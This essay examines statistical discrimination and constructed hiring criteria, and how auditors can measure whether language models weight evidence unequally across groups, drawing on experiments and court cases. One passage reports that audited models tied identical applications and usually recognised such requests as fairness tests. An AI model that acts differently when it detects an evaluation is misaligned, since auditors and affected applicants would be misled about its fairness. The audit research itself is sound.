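Even a real difference between groups wouldn't justify unequal weights if the model had no grounds for assuming it. Bohren and colleagues use the term "inaccurate statistical discrimination" for unequal treatment that comes from false beliefs about groups, including false beliefs about how precise their signals are. They reviewed 105 economics papers that tested for discrimination. Of these, 49 tried to distinguish discrimination based on dislike from discrimination based on beliefs, but only seven tested whether the beliefs were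 accurate.

The omission matters because decisions alone can't reveal the source. The evaluator in the earlier example gives group B's scores a weight of 0.4 and hires at an estimate of 65. Another evaluator might give everyone's scores a weight of 0.8 but require an estimate of 80 from group B. Both would make the same decisions, hiring members of group B who score 87.5 or higher.

An experiment by Bohren and colleagues shows the problem. Some participants answered a set of questions. Others, acting as employers, made wage offers to 20 of these workers based on profiles that gave details such as age, gender and country but not performance. Employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better, by a margin that wasn't statistically significant. A researcher who assumed that the employers knew this would have diagnosed prejudice against Americans. But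 the employers, when asked, predicted that Americans would do much worse than Indians. After they learned the true averages, their offers to ten more workers shifted in the direction of the facts. The experiment tested beliefs about average performance, but the same method would work for beliefs about reliability. Researchers would ask people what they believe, compare it with the truth, then tell them the truth and see whether their judgments change.

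The urn experiment by Arnold and colleagues comes close to doing this for language models. All the participants were equally reliable, so the smaller GPT-5.6 model had no factual basis for distrusting Black participants more. Feedback nearly closed the racial gap in most configurations, much as the employers' mistakes shrank once they knew the averages.

Aigner and Cain were sceptical that mistakes could explain lasting discrimination, because employers who misjudge people should lose out to competitors. They allowed one exception: the mistake can survive if all current and potential employers make it. This exception mattered little in 1977, but it matters more if many employers screen applicants with the same few models. Bohren and colleagues add that false beliefs can persist wherever evaluators get little or no feedback, as when employers never find out how well rejected applicants would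 have worked.

A justified difference in weight should also be consistent across prompts. If packages really were weaker evidence for one group, their weight should be reduced by about the same amount whatever the order of the questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 model fails this test too, because when it didn't dismiss Black participants' reports outright, it gave them slightly more weight on average than it gave white participants' reports. It is hard to think of a fact about Black participants that would justify both responses.

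### Moral objections and replies

Even if the defence passes all these tests, many people would still object that an evaluator should judge each person as an individual. Taken literally, this rules out too much. The economist Lester Thurow defined statistical discrimination as judging someone by the average characteristics of their group rather than their own. Aigner and Cain asked in reply whether a test score is a person's own characteristic or just places them in the group of people with that score. The same question applies to the package, which is evidence about the man at the door only because of what people with packages usually do.

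In "Treating People as Individuals" (2013), the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson proposed a narrower duty, to give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has used their autonomy to shape their own life. An evaluator may still use generalisations, provided they don't displace that evidence. By that standard, unequal weight is in one respect worse than an unequal starting belief, because good evidence can make up for a low starting belief but a low weight reduces the effect of the evidence itself. A member of group B would need a score of 110 to reach the estimate of 74 that a member of group A reaches with a score of 80, which is impossible if the test is marked out of 100.

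Other philosophers argue that the more morally serious it would be to be wrong about someone, the more evidence is needed to justify a belief about them, a view known as moral encroachment. A standard example is the historian John Hope Franklin, who in 1995 hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men in the building were staff, so the odds favoured her guess that he was too.

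Rima Basu argues that a belief like the woman's, that Franklin was an attendant, can itself wrong the person it is about, even when the evidence seems to support it. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that the woman wasn't justified in taking her guess for granted, given the harm a mistake would do him. Bolinger adds that when many people rely on the same generalisation, their mistakes repeatedly harm the same group. Sarah Moss holds that people forming beliefs about someone often have a moral duty to keep in mind that the person may be an exception to the statistics. Anyone who kept this in mind couldn't claim to know that Franklin was an attendant.

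Critics reply that justification depends only on evidence, and that how much a mistake would hurt Franklin doesn't affect how likely he is to work there. Georgi Gardiner argues in "Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment" (2018) that we can explain what is morally wrong with such beliefs without supposing that moral stakes change what counts as good evidence. Another reply is that the woman was wrong in how she acted, since she could have thought Franklin was probably staff and still asked politely.

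This dispute matters less than it might seem for a system whose verdicts people act on, because both sides can agree that how harmful a mistake would be should affect what one does. Even if moral encroachment is right, it doesn't support the reliability defence. It raises the threshold for accusing the man with the package, and gives no reason to discount the evidence in his favour.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) defines testimonial injustice as a hearer giving a speaker less credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Her main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the jury won't believe Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. In the terms of the model above, his testimony is the signal and the jurors have set its γ far too low. Fricker treats it as an honest mistake, not an injustice, when a hearer doubts a truthful speaker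 because of good but misleading evidence that the speaker is unreliable. Her account and the reliability defence therefore both depend on whether the hearer has grounds for the discount.

Fricker proposes that hearers should notice when prejudice has probably lowered their trust in a speaker and raise it again. Instructions may not easily produce this correction in a language model, because telling the smaller GPT-5.6 model to disregard the descriptions only led it to discount evidence from every group.

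### Comparing jurors side by side

For decades, American courts have had to decide whether applying a reason to one person but not to another is evidence of discrimination. During jury selection, each side may use peremptory strikes to remove some prospective jurors without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use these strikes to remove people because of their race. If the defence shows that a strike looks racially motivated, the prosecutor must offer a race-neutral reason, and the judge then decides whether it was the real one.

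The leading case on how to test the reason is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005). Texas prosecutors in a death penalty trial had struck 10 of the 11 eligible Black members of the jury panel. One, Billy Jean Fields, firmly supported the death penalty. The prosecutor said he struck Fields over his views on rehabilitation. But the opinions, abridged in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's textbook *American Constitutionalism*, describe three panel members who weren't Black and had made comparable remarks. One, Sandra Hearn, believed in the death penalty "if a criminal cannot be rehabilitated". The prosecutors accepted all three without asking further about those remarks.

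The Court held that if a prosecutor's reason for striking a Black panel member applies just as well to a similar panel member of another race whom the prosecutor accepted, that tends to prove purposeful discrimination. It also limited the prosecutors to the reasons they had given. A lower court had defended the strike of another Black man, Joe Warren, by citing his general ambivalence about the death penalty, but the prosecutor had never mentioned that. A similar rule would be useful with language models. If a model's explanation never mentions the reliability of packages, an auditor shouldn't accept reliability as the reason just because someone thought of it later.

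Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the jurors weren't alike. The prosecutor had struck Warren both for his answers and because his brother had a conviction, while the white jurors matched him only on the answers. In Thomas's view, a fair comparison needs people who match on every reason the prosecutor gave. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, and repeated in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019) that the white juror need not be identical to the struck juror. Thomas's objection has some force in a courtroom, where no two people have given all the same answers, but it doesn't apply to a counterfactual pair, because the auditor has changed only the group.

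The comparison depends on what the record contains. In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), the Court warned that comparing jurors from a transcript long afterwards can mislead, because further questions at the time might have revealed differences. It relied on the comparison anyway, because the trial judge had thoroughly explored the jurors' other obligations. The prosecutor had struck a Black student teacher who was worried about missing classes, but kept a white contractor who had two houses to finish and a wife recovering from surgery. *Flowers* describes a way to defeat the method. A prosecutor who questions Black panel members closely and white ones hardly at all will find reasons to strike the Black members and leave no record of the white members to compare. An AI agent that gathers its own evidence could create the same gap by investigating one group more closely than another.

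A single mismatch may also prove little. In *Flowers*, the Court said that striking Carolyn Wright might have been acceptable in another context. It ruled against the state after also considering other evidence, including that prosecutors had struck 41 of the 42 Black panel members they could have struck over six trials. Judges can disagree even when the record is strong. Justice Stephen Breyer counted 23 judges who had considered Miller-El's claim over 17 years, of whom 6 had found a violation and 16 had not. He added that even the prosecutor who makes a strike may be unaware of the basis for it. Still, in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), a five-to-four majority of the U.S. Supreme Court observed that comparing jurors is often the only way to prove a violation, and ruled that the defence must get the chance to argue it.

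In jury selection, the law doesn't accept the statistical defence. *Flowers* restates the rule from *Batson* that prosecutors may not strike Black jurors on the assumption that they will favour a Black defendant, and the rule has no exception for prosecutors who think the assumption is accurate. The Court also doesn't let unfairness to one person offset unfairness to another, which is how Aigner and Cain's two groups ended up being treated equally on average.

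These rulings bind lawyers picking juries and require proof of a discriminatory purpose, a test that is hard to apply to a language model. An auditor can answer the narrower question of whether race changed the decision better than a judge can. A judge can't have Fields questioned again as a white man, but an auditor can give a model the same case with only the race changed, as many times as necessary.

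## Choosing the criteria after seeing the person

A prosecutor can hear two jurors make the same remark, remember both correctly, and hold it against only one. Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in hiring and university admissions. An evaluator sees each candidate's qualifications accurately, prefers one candidate for some other reason, and then decides that the job requires the qualifications that candidate has.

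In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) named this practice after casuistry, clever reasoning that bends general principles to suit a particular case. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published a similar account a year later, using the term "constructed criteria". Both accounts differ from the more familiar idea that stereotypes distort what people see. A stereotype leads an evaluator to think a woman less tough than a man with the same record, whereas an evaluator who constructs criteria gives her full credit for toughness but then decides that toughness isn't very important.

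### How a shifting criterion decides the outcome

Suppose a city is choosing a police chief and scores each candidate out of ten for street experience and for education. One candidate has 9 for experience and 4 for education, and the other has 4 and 9. The overall score is

*w* × experience + (1 − *w*) × education

where *w* is the share of the score that depends on experience. The experienced candidate gets 4 + 5*w* and the educated one gets 9 − 5*w*, so they tie when *w* is 0.5. At 0.6 the experienced candidate wins by 7 to 6, and at 0.4 the educated one does. Both weights are reasonable. But an evaluator who uses 0.6 when the man is the experienced candidate and 0.4 when he is the educated one will pick the man by 7 to 6 every time, without misjudging anyone's record.

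This works only when the credentials conflict. If one candidate scores 9 on both counts and the other scores 4 on both, no choice of *w* changes the order. Intermediate cases require an extreme weight. Suppose the woman scores 9 for experience and 8 for education, while the man scores 4 and 9. He ranks higher only if *w* is below 1/6, which counts education more than five times as heavily as experience. Few people could defend that for a police chief. The account therefore predicts the most discrimination in mixed cases, and little where one candidate is plainly better.

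It also predicts a pattern that unreliable evidence can't explain, in which a degree counts for a lot when the preferred candidate has one and for little when he doesn't.

(Choices alone don't show that the criteria moved, since a flat bonus for every man could produce the same ones. Researchers have to ask evaluators what the job requires, or take away the chance to change it.)

### The laboratory studies

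Gordon Hodson, John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner tested the prediction about mixed cases in "Processes in Racial Discrimination" (2002). White participants assessed Black or white university applicants whose credentials were strong, weak or mixed. Mixed applicants had good test scores and a poor school record, or the reverse. Discrimination appeared mainly in the mixed cases, among participants who scored higher on a measure of prejudice. These participants also weighted the conflicting credentials differently depending on the applicant's race, in ways that could justify rating Black applicants lower.

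Norton and colleagues ran six studies on jobs and college admissions, covering both gender and race. In one, men chose between two candidates for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. About three-quarters picked the better-educated candidate when they didn't know either candidate's gender or when that candidate was a man, but fewer than half did when that candidate was a woman. Across the studies, participants inflated the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. They did this whether they favoured their own group or another, so casuistry doesn't require hostility towards anybody.

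Uhlmann and Cohen's "Constructed Criteria" (2005) reports three studies. In the first, each participant read about a single applicant for police chief, either a man or a woman, who was either streetwise or well educated. Participants didn't think the man and the woman had different strengths, but they rated education as more important when the man had it than when he lacked it. They made no such adjustment for the woman. For a job stereotyped as female, the adjustment favoured women. Participants who considered themselves more objective shifted the criteria more.

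The last study matters most for anyone who wants a remedy. Some participants had to commit to their hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender, and this eliminated the discrimination. The freedom to settle the criteria late must therefore have been part of the cause, because an earlier commitment about education probably would not have stopped people who were simply choosing the man and making up a reason afterwards.

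### What happened when others tried again

These experiments were small, and the best-known one failed to replicate. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) combined the first police chief study with materials from a 2007 follow-up by Uhlmann and Cohen, recruited a much larger sample, and registered their predictions in advance. Uhlmann was on the team. They found none of the original effects, and several results went in the opposite direction.

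Male evaluators preferred female candidates overall, and more strongly after a prompt that made the evaluators feel objective. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on what participants thought the job required, but participants who rated their own objectivity highly set criteria that favored female candidates. Only female evaluators showed anything like the earlier pattern of discrimination against women, and that result disappeared under other reasonable analyses.

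The average participant didn't shift the criteria at all. The result for the self-described objective participants is consistent with people still constructing criteria, but now to favour women. However, a theory that counts a shift in either direction as support is hard to refute. Tierney and colleagues suspect that many men were overcorrecting. Participants who had taken part in a similar study before were more likely to favour women, as were those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. Because the men were the ones who favoured women, and men are more likely to report a fear of looking sexist, the team leaned towards the explanation that they were managing appearances. Attitudes may also have changed in the fifteen years between the experiments.

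The replication didn't retest whether committing to criteria in advance helps, but the evidence for that is better. Tierney and colleagues also reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Charles Ebersole, one of the team. Participants read about studies that used different methods to compare day care with home care and reached conflicting results. People who hadn't committed to a method beforehand tended to reject whichever one had produced the result they disbelieved. Those who first had to say which method was more valid didn't show this tendency.

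*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews two further tests. In the first, Chang and Cikara (2022) asked people to choose a partner for a trivia game. Committing first to objective criteria, such as the partner's past trivia performance, reduced bias by gender, nationality and weight. The second was a contest between 30 ways of reducing favouritism towards attractive applicants in a mock admissions task. Committing to specific criteria was among the most effective, and it worked whether the researchers supplied the criteria or the participants wrote their own. The best method was practice with immediate feedback on whether each judgment was right.

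The claim that people adjust the criteria for a police chief to favour a man is poorly supported, but results from several tasks support the claim that setting criteria in advance makes judgments more even. Most of those results come from students or online volunteers making hypothetical decisions, as Axt and To acknowledge.

### Employers outside the laboratory

For "Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned names to employers in Boston and Chicago. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with white-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for those with Black-sounding names.

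This is thin evidence of unequal weighting of the same credentials, although it looks like that and people often cite it that way. The gains differ by 1.8 percentage points. With about 1,200 résumés in each of the four groups, the margin of error on that difference is about 3 points either way, so chance could easily have produced it. The experiment's main finding, that white names received about 50% more callbacks, is far more secure.

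Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, report an experiment more than seven times as large. In 2016 and 2017 they sent 36,880 applications from invented new graduates to 9,220 job advertisements. They classified the jobs by how much an employer could rely on easily verified evidence, such as tests and certificates, and how much on judgment. In management jobs, which call for analytical and interpersonal skills that are hard to judge from a résumé, the callback rate for Black men was 5.1 percentage points lower than for white men with equivalent applications. In office and administrative support, the gap was 1.7 points.

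They also assigned credentials at random. An internship in sales and client work raised callbacks substantially, as did a combination of programming and data analysis. In jobs that left little to the employer's judgment, these credentials narrowed the gap between white men and everyone else by 4.1 and 3.7 points. Both estimates exceed the whole gap in those jobs, which was about two points, but they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. The credentials didn't narrow the gap in jobs that left a lot to judgment.

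This supports structured criteria, but it isn't evidence that employers construct them. If employers in the more subjective jobs had been playing down the credentials of applicants who weren't white men, the credentials would have helped those applicants less. On average they helped everyone about equally, and the gap stayed where it was. In the terms used earlier, that is closer to a lower starting belief than to a lower weight. In the more structured jobs the weights were unequal, but in favour of the applicants who had been behind. (Other résumé experiments have come out differently again. Braun and colleagues cite a 2015 study by John Nunley and others as evidence that racial gaps can widen when applicants have better credentials.)

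Braun and colleagues explain their results with a version of the reliability model, in which subjective judgments are noisier for minority applicants than for white men. But an employer who chooses the criteria after seeing the applicant could also do so more easily for a management job than for a clerical one. The callback data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because nobody asked the employers what they were looking for. The comparison between kinds of job also wasn't randomised, and jobs that rely on judgment differ from others in many ways.

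### Does the account fit a language model?

Self-image is part of the explanation for this effect in people. Norton and colleagues argue that casuistry lets people discriminate while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves. There is no good reason to think that a language model has a self-image to protect, so if the effect depended on one, it shouldn't appear in models.

Choosing criteria after the fact may not depend on wanting a particular result. Some of the parents in Ebersole's experiment believed that care at home was better for children but used day care, or planned to, so they hoped for one result and expected the other. An experiment in 2011 had found that such parents favoured whichever method made day care look good. In Ebersole's larger sample, people instead judged the evidence by what they already expected, whether or not they wanted it to be true, and committing to a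 method beforehand stopped them. A system with expectations but no wishes could show the same bias.

A model could also plausibly pick up the habit from its training data, which include many references, appraisals and explanations of who got the job. People often wrote these after the decision, choosing standards that made it look right. Once something in the input has tilted it towards one candidate, a model that has learned to continue such texts might tend to stress the importance of that candidate's strengths. This is a conjecture, and neither the experiments on people nor the results on models discussed so far establish it. The hiring model that Hoffmann and colleagues studied gave some facts slightly different weights for different groups, but that doesn't show that its criteria changed to suit a favoured candidate's credentials.

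The police chief design would show whether a model constructs its criteria this way. An auditor would give the model one applicant per session, vary the applicant's gender and which credential the applicant has, and ask how much each credential matters for the job. With ordinary unequal weights, the model would rate education as more important for one gender than for the other. With constructed criteria, it would rate education as more important for a man who has it than for a man who doesn't, with no such difference for women, or the reverse. The auditor should use a different job and different credentials from those in the published study, which may well be in the model's training data.

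That is like using a participant who has done the experiment before, and it could push the results in the same direction. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, had 20 language models choose between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a promotion, a loan or a university place. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, although each pair of documents appeared twice with the genders swapped. The men in the replication of the police chief study also leaned towards women, but the resemblance is suggestive at most. Developers train models to avoid sexist answers, but the experiment recorded only whom the models chose, so it can't show whether they were overcorrecting, let alone whether they did so by adjusting the criteria.

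### Fixing the criteria first

The obvious remedy for choosing criteria late is to write a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each, before looking at any candidate. In the police chief example, an evaluator who has committed to a *w* of 0.6 must choose the experienced candidate in both versions, which is the man in one and the woman in the other.

A researcher can make human evaluators choose their criteria first by withholding the applicants' files until they have done so. A language model reads its whole input before it writes anything, so putting the instruction "first decide on your criteria" above an applicant's file doesn't make the model decide before it has seen the applicant. The auditor has to ask for the criteria and weights in a session that contains only the job description, save them, and reuse them unchanged for every applicant. It is also safer to have ordinary software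 multiply the scores by the weights than to ask the model for an overall impression that takes the rubric into account.

This guarantees that the weights are equal, but the scores can still be unfair. In the version where the woman has 9 for experience and 4 for education, and the man has 4 and 9, she should win by 7 to 6 with *w* fixed at 0.6. If the model scores her experience as 7 instead of 9 because it discounts her kind of police work, her total falls to 5.8 and she loses. The bias has moved from the weights into the scores, where it may be harder to notice. Vague criteria such as "leadership" or "fit" leave the most room for this.

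A rubric can also be unfair from the start. Axt and To give the example of a bank officer who commits to judging loan applicants by payment history. The officer may apply this criterion consistently and still disadvantage Black applicants, whose credit records partly reflect past discrimination. A counterfactual pair wouldn't detect this unfairness, because the payment history is the same in both halves.

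A rubric can also be difficult to write. *Why so Few, Still?*, an article on women of colour in universities, notes that search committees can find it hard to write down exactly what they want. Employers are likely to have the same difficulty with the management jobs in which Braun and colleagues found the largest gaps, so a rubric may be hardest to write for the jobs where it would help most.

Even so, commitment has a better record than telling evaluators to be careful. Axt and To describe an experiment in which people learned that age, attractiveness, gender and race might sway them, but went on favouring attractive applicants as much as before. Rewarding accuracy with a donation to a charity of the participant's choice didn't help either. They argue this is because most people already want to be fair but don't know what to do differently. Commitment gives them something specific to do.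 It's unclear whether it works on models for the same reason, but general instructions have a poor record there too, as in the urn experiment.

### Hiding the group

A model can't adjust its criteria to a person's group if it can't tell which group that is. Rozado tested this by deleting the field that stated each candidate's gender. The share of choices that went to the woman fell from 56.4% to 54.1%, which removed about a third of the lean towards women. The rest probably remained because the candidates' names were still there.

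When the ethnicity field was included, the models chose white candidates less often than others. The difference was statistically significant but extremely small, and it disappeared when the field was deleted, even though names might still have hinted at ethnicity. The models showed little bias in decisions where being chosen harmed the person, such as layoffs or evictions. They chose men 51.3% of the time in these cases, and ethnicity made no significant difference in any model.

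Rozado also found that the order of the files influenced the models' choices, which masking doesn't prevent. In the favourable scenarios of the gender experiment, the models picked whichever candidate came first 57.2% of the time, so order mattered slightly more than the candidates' gender. An employer who hid every name but always listed applicants alphabetically would still give some of them an arbitrary advantage. Running each comparison in both orders fixes this.

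Deleting names as well may not be enough to hide an applicant's gender. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy. They left out the field that stated the applicant's gender and converted the résumés, essays, transcripts and reference letters into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's content. Given the embeddings for one randomly chosen man and one randomly chosen woman, a simple statistical model could still identify which was which 99.6% of the time. Besides names, applications can reveal gender through pronouns in reference letters, words such as "daughter" or "waitress", and memberships of fraternities and sororities. Isley and colleagues warn that traces of gender often remain even after redaction.

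They also showed what follows if such traces survive. They took the scores that admissions officers had given, on a scale from 4 to 20, and deliberately corrupted them, raising men's scores by an average of *b* points and lowering women's by the same amount. They then trained a model to predict the corrupted scores from the embeddings. When they rewrote applications to change only the signs of gender, the predicted advantage of the male version was close to

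0.912 × 2*b* − 0.67

The 0.912 measures how strongly the rewriting changed the apparent gender. If the embeddings had contained no information about gender, this value would have been zero, and the model could not have passed on the corruption. At a *b* of 2.5, the formula gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points, and the model's top fifth of applicants contained almost no women.

The −0.67 means that a model trained on the original, uncorrupted scores favoured women. Isley and colleagues think the embeddings missed some relevant characteristics that were more common among women in this pool, so the model used signs of gender as a substitute. When they gave a model richer information about past academic performance, the bias almost vanished. Incomplete information can therefore produce bias even without any prejudice in the data.

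Masking has drawbacks too. It removes information that someone might legitimately need, and in some settings it is impractical. For example, a doorbell camera can't easily describe a visitor without filming him. An organisation that masks should also keep the group labels somewhere the model can't see them, because without them nobody can check whether outcomes differ between groups. Rozado recommends combining masking with monitoring in this way.

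### Scoring one criterion at a time

Isley and colleagues' remedy combines a rubric with a statistical model. They drew up hundreds of specific items, covering coursework, grades, work experience and the contents of reference letters, and had language models score each application on each item. A second model then predicted the overall score from those item scores alone. Compared with models trained on ordinary embeddings, this approach reduced the disparities between men and women and improved the quality of the selected group.

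In a model of this simple, linear kind, each item has a single weight for everyone, so nothing can count for more because a man has it. What remains is the problem of biased scores, and here there is an exact result. If an auditor changes only the signs of gender in the applications, the average change in the final score is

Σ (average change in the item's score × the item's weight)

added up over all the items. If the gender swap lowers the average "leadership" score by 0.5 and leadership has a weight of 0.8, women lose 0.4 points from that item. If no item's score changes, women lose nothing, however biased the past decisions were. An auditor can therefore test the rubric item by item and drop or rewrite the ones that move, which is much easier than finding out why an overall impression changed.

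Because the second model learns its weights from past decisions, the method has a limit that matters particularly for constructed criteria. Isley and colleagues' analysis of corrupted scores assumes that the corruption depends only on the applicant's gender, like a flat bonus for men. When evaluators construct criteria, the size of the favour also depends on which credentials the man has. If past committees praised experience in men who had it and education in men who had that, the learned weights would blend the two, and the proof doesn't guarantee that the blend is sensible. If men in the past mostly had experience, the committees' habit could become a permanent and perfectly consistent preference for experience. People who know the job would have to check whether the weights make sense.

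## Measuring unequal weight, with hiring as the test case

An employer who lets a model score applicants without a rubric has to infer from the scores which weights the model used and whether they were the same for everyone. Hiring suits this kind of test because a résumé is a list of separate facts, so a researcher can remove one and leave the rest alone. That is much harder with a video of someone on a porch.

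### Main effects and interaction effects

Measuring one clue's weight in two groups takes four scores, with and without the clue in each group. Researchers usually fit all four with one equation:

score = b0 + b1·clue + b2·group + b3·(clue × group)

Here *clue* is 1 for applicants with a given credential and 0 for those without it, while *group* is 1 for group B and 0 for group A. A group A applicant without the credential scores b0. The credential adds b1 in group A, and b2 is the gap between the groups among applicants without it. The product clue × group is 1 only for group B applicants with the credential, so b3, the difference in weight, is how much more (or less) the credential adds for them than for group A.

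| | Without the credential | With the credential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Group B | 40 | 70 | 30 |

For these scores b0 is 50, b1 is 10, b2 is −10 and b3 is 20. If half of each group has the credential, both groups average 55, so an auditor who compares averages will not see that the credential adds three times as many points for group B as for group A.

A main effect is the average change in the score when one feature changes. In the table, the main effect of the credential is 20 and the main effect of the group is zero. An interaction effect is the amount by which a clue's effect differs between groups, which is also 20 here. (It is easy to mistake b2 for the main effect of the group. It is −10 in this example because it compares only people without the credential.)

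The averages match only because half of the applicants have the credential. If 80% had it, group B would average 64 and group A 58. If 20% had it, group B would average 46 and group A 52. Two auditors could therefore test the same model, one with strong résumés and one with weak ones, and report opposite biases.

An interaction can also depend on the scale. The courier's package, for example, had the same weight for every man in log-odds but not in raw probabilities. The interaction in the table doesn't depend on the scale, because group B starts behind and finishes ahead, and stretching or squeezing the scale can't change which group is ahead at either point.

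### Crossing every feature with every other

A factorial design produces the necessary scores by including every combination of the features under study. Two features with two values each give four profiles, and five such features give 32. Each credential then appears equally often with each group and with every other credential, so nothing else on the résumé can explain a difference. Economists who send invented applications to real employers can rarely cover every combination, but having a model score thousands of profiles costs little.

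Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how results can be misleading when a test doesn't pair every application with names from both groups. They had five recent models judge invented job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients whose files differed only in the name. In a side test, they reworded the instructions for some of the job applications, and the gap between Black and white applicants seemed to shift by −0.32. But in that subset, the Black names were on weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 out of 5 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the white names. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to −0.01.

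Showing the model one applicant at a time is also better, because a tie between identical applications doesn't measure how much a credential counts. When Vohra and Ravikiran put four identical applications side by side under four names, the models ranked them equal every time. The models also tied every set that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties between names are not good evidence of fairness or of caution about race. When asked afterwards what such a request had been for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

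Measuring an interaction takes much more data than measuring a main effect. Suppose each of the four cells in the table holds *n* scores with standard deviation σ. The main effect of the credential is the average of two differences, one from each group, and has a standard error of σ/√*n*. The interaction is one difference minus the other, and has a standard error of 2σ/√*n*. Measuring it with the same precision therefore takes four times as many scores. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, detecting it as reliably as the main effect takes sixteen times as many.

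Vohra and Ravikiran had this problem with a different kind of interaction. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. To test whether the same happens in hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran estimated how much the racial gap changed between the two formats. The whole experiment used 40,726 requests, and the estimate was +0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. They acknowledge that this interval includes a reversal as large as the one in the aid study.

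They also planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, though the interval for the smaller one included zero. Anyone looking for unequal weights could do the same by adding a few points to one credential for one group and checking that the estimate of b3 is correct. Without such a check, an audit that finds no difference may simply have been too small to detect one.

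### How one model weighed freelancers' profiles

Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment on freelancers estimated b3 for many clues at once. They chose full-stack developers, programmers who build both the visible part of a website and the systems behind it, in France. They took realistic values for each part of a profile from the marketplace's own data, covering skills, experience, daily rate, reputation on the platform, working arrangements, past employers and education. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arabic man. (They left out Arabic women, who are very rare in that part of the market.)

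Crossing these features gave 10,800 profiles, and pairing each with 16 project descriptions gave 172,800 pairs. The features as listed multiply to 21,600 profiles, so either the list contains a mistake or the crossing wasn't complete. For each pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash estimated the chance of hiring on a ten-point scale and gave a justification of up to two sentences. It scored every pair three times, and the scores differed between runs for only 2.5% of pairs. The average score was 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

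The average effects of the names were close to zero, and the professional features mattered far more. Hoffmann and colleagues report that the largest penalty, 2.25 points, was for too little experience. The penalty was 1.19 points for having no reputation on the platform and 0.06 for having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's.

They then let each of these effects differ by group. The table compares the penalties for the same shortcoming between a man with a European name and a man with an Arabic one, calculated from the main penalties and the interactions.

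| Shortcoming | European name | Arabic name | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 | −2.18 | +0.071 |
| No projects, ratings or badge | −1.19 | −1.26 | −0.068 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.69 | −0.67 | +0.019 |
| Prefers remote work for an on-site job | −0.50 | −0.47 | +0.029 |
| Five past projects but no badge | −0.31 | −0.35 | −0.039 |

An Arabic name also carried a starting penalty of 0.026 when everything in the profile matched the project. A man with an Arabic name therefore scored about 0.045 points above an otherwise identical European if both were inexperienced, and about 0.094 points below if both had no reputation. These advantages and disadvantages nearly cancel in the average. The pattern is the same as in the invented table of credentials, but the effects are hundreds of times smaller.

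The model Hoffmann and colleagues tested is more fairly described as applying the same criteria to different groups with slightly different weights. They conclude that it "applies fundamentally different evaluation criteria", but their results don't support this. The five shortcomings in the table have the same order of importance for both groups, and each lowers the score for both. The largest interaction changes the penalty for inexperience by 3%. An equation with no interactions accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, and a more flexible method that could use any combination of features accounted for only 93%. By a rough calculation, the interaction between inexperience and an Arabic name explains less than 0.02% of the variation.

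Such small differences were detectable only because the experiment was so large. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the inexperience interaction would be around 0.005 points. With a hundredth of the data, it would be 0.05, and an interaction of 0.071 would be hard to tell from chance. But with enough pairs, almost any difference will be statistically significant.

The differences can still do harm. A disadvantage of 0.094 is equivalent to taking a full point from one profile in eleven. If a platform ranks freelancers by score and shows clients the top few, even small differences decide between people who are otherwise level, and every newcomer with an Arabic name would start with this disadvantage. The effect would be small, though, and most of it would disappear for newcomers who were also inexperienced.

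All five authors work for Malt, the marketplace they studied, so they had real profiles to build on and a model the company used, but the company also has an interest in the result. The paper's strong wording doesn't make its product look good, however. The paper also concludes that penalties are more severe for minority candidates who only partly match the required skills, but the interaction it reports for men with Arabic names and distant skills is +0.019, which is more lenient.

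The paper describes the differences for women but omits most of the figures. The model penalized women more for experience in the wrong industry and for charging too little, and less for inexperience or having only a bachelor's degree. Regardless of group, people with only a bachelor's degree also lost 0.066 fewer points for inexperience than people with a master's, a difference about as large as the interaction with an Arabic name.

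Two smaller follow-ups suggest that the near-zero averages are specific to the set-up. Names had more influence relative to the other features when the model ranked three freelancers against each other instead of scoring them one at a time. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the scoring for writers of search-optimised web content, a field with more women than men on the platform, women scored significantly lower on average and men with Arabic names scored slightly higher.

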